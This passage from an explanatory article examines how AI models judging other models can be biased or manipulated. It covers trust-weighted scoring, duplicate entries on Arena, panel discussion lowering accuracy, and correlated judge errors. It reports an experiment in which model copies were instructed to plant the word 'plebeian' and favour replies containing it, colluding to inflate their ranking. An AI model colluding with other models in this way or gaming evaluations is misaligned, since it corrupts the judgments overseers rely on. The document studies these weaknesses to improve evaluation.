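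A statistical model uses these choices to estimate how often each judge would pick each model's reply as the best in the group. This frequency is the judge's trust in that model, and each judge's trust values add up to 1. A model's final score is the average trust it receives, with each judge weighted by its own final score. Because this definition is circular, a computer can find the scores by starting with equal weights, calculating the scores, using them as the new weights and repeating until the scores stop changing.

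Suppose model Z follows the constitution best, and a fair judge would give it a share of 0.5. Models X and Y write long, flowery replies and favor that style when they grade.

| Judge | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, Z scores (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.50)/3 = 0.23. Its judgements count for less in the next round, so its score falls to 0.19, then 0.18, and settles at 0.17. If X and Y had judged as Z does, Z would have scored 0.5. Chang and colleagues convert the scores to an Elo scale on which the average share corresponds to 1500. The bias lowers Z's rating from 1570, clearly first, to 1380, clearly last.

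The weighting makes the bias worse here, since a simple average would have left Z at 0.23. The method assumes that models whose behaviour fits the constitution better are also better judges of it. That could help when one judge is poor and the rest are good, but when most of the group share a bias, the weighting gives more influence to the models that have it.

The researchers did guard against one common bias, a judge's tendency to favor a reply because of its position. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second reply in both orders 40% of the time when it didn't comment on each reply, and 26% of the time when it did. But swapping the order can't reveal a preference for a certain length or style.

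Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate favouritism. They told some copies of a model to slip the word "plebeian" into their replies and to prefer any reply that contained it. With three ordinary participants and up to five of these conspirators, the conspirators' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The ordinary participants' scores hardly changed relative to one another, but the researchers had fixed those participants' average score, so this doesn't show that the overall ranking was unaffected. The conspirators didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would take over the ranking once they formed a majority.

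The scores partly reflect how models behave. When five models played roles such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant, the roles explained 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying models 21%. The models' ratings of one another also differed from their ratings of themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself the least kind of five models, but the group ranked it second.

### Entering the same model twice

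A developer can also move a ranking even when all the judges are unbiased. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, the judges are people who don't know which models they are comparing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can gain by entering near-identical copies of a model. Each copy receives its own random sample of votes, and the developer can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

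Hays and colleagues prove that entering an extra copy helps any model with a real but uncertain chance of coming first, provided there are enough models and votes. The top model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, so a little luck can move a model up several places. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

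As a remedy, the researchers propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. A model's score would then be capped at the lowest score of any model ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies and the one it ranked first scores 1,490 while the other scores 1,510, the second copy's score drops to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, the first copy keeps its 1,510. In both cases the developer's best score is the first copy's, so entering the second adds almost nothing. The method also makes the overall ranking more accurate if developers rank their models honestly, but they sometimes have a reason not to. A developer hoping to win the category for freely downloadable models might rank such a model above a better closed one, so that bad luck for the closed model can't lower the free model's score.

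This remedy would not be enough when models are the judges, because each copy then adds a vote as well as another chance to win. In the example with X, Y and Z, a copy of X would add another judge that favors flowery replies. In a tournament like SKATE, a copy would add another question writer whose questions may suit the original.

### Panels that talk

Developers also use groups of models that don't compete. Several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and the majority answer is used. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the majority vote before discussion with the vote after two rounds of it. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered samples of 100 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

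Discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups on the common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge, and in four on mathematics. The table shows some of the larger changes, in percentages of correct answers.

| Group | Test | Best member alone | Vote before discussion | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, two Mistral | General knowledge | 55.6 | 40.0 | 28.0 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | General knowledge | 82.6 | 65.8 | 58.8 |
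| One of each | General knowledge | 82.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | Mathematics | 93.2 | 88.4 | 92.8 |

Even where discussion helped in these examples, the group did worse than its best member working alone. The weaker models often persuaded the strong one.

Overall, more models switched from right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. This count exaggerates the problem a little for groups that start out mostly right. If 80 of 100 answers are right and discussion flips a random 5%, four right answers become wrong and only one wrong answer becomes right. The drops in majority-vote accuracy are better evidence of harm. Wynn and colleagues also found that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it. Lone dissenters in the model juries that watched debates behaved similarly.

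To counter this, the researchers told the models that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This did not reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them. The payoff appeared only in the instructions, and no training followed. The experiment therefore shows that mentioning a reward is not enough, but it provides little evidence about what models would learn from receiving one.

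Discussion might also produce agreement without accuracy on questions that have no single right answer. If several models review a conference paper and read one another's reviews, for example, their ratings could move closer together without moving closer to the ratings that people would give.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Agreement is persuasive because independent judges rarely make the same mistake. If their errors are related, a panel is worth less than its size suggests, and a standard formula in statistics measures the loss. Suppose K judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the panel's average score, relative to the variance of a single judge's, is

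[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

When eight judges have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average score is 4.5/8, or 0.56, of a single judge's variance. This is the same reduction that about 1/0.56, or 1.8, independent judges would give. Adding more judges barely helps, because the relative variance can never fall below the correlation, ρ. Even a thousand such judges would reduce the variance less than two independent ones.

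| Correlation between judges' errors | Independent judges that a panel of eight is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives a sense of how related such errors can be. The study tested 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on judging whether other models' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning were right. The best judge was correct in 89.55% of 64,824 verdicts. Taking majority votes from every possible jury of three among the five best judges added only 0.06%. Three judges that were each right 89% of the time and made independent errors would reach about 97%. The five judges came from just two families of models, but different families can also find the same questions hard. All the best judges did well on mathematics and much worse on one common-sense test.

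Laddha and colleagues also let three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise them for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every arrangement they tried, whether the judges were different models or copies of one. It fell although the judges had the correct answer and needed only to compare it with the answer they were marking.

Discussion may do harm partly by raising the correlation between judges. If it raises the correlation among eight judges from 0.2 to 0.8, the panel goes from being equivalent to 3.3 independent judges to being equivalent to 1.2, even if each judge is as accurate as before. The final vote will also look more decisive, since more of the judges agree. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, because it rewards models for shared mistakes as much as for shared knowledge.

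### Conformity and contrarianism

A critic that objects to everything adds no information, and neither does a judge that always agrees with the rest of its panel. But the critic's spurious objections still give an overseer something to examine, while the judge's conformity removes disagreement that might have prompted a closer look.

A judge is sometimes right to give way to a majority, however. Suppose eight judges are each right 80% of the time, and seven call an answer wrong while one calls it right. If all eight judged independently, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the seven are correct, and the eighth should change its mind. If six of the seven merely copied the first, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the odds are even. The eighth judge can't always tell these cases apart from the discussion, because a judge that copies a verdict can still give its own fluent reasons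 for it. A designer can tell them apart by collecting every verdict before any judge reads the others, as EigenBench does.

Wynn and colleagues suggest rewarding models for checking claims independently, or penalising them for agreement they can't support. If the designer can't tell whether agreement is well supported, the penalty can end up falling on all agreement. It would then favour dissent whether or not the dissent is correct, and a large enough penalty would lead a judge to dissent from a verdict it thinks is probably right.
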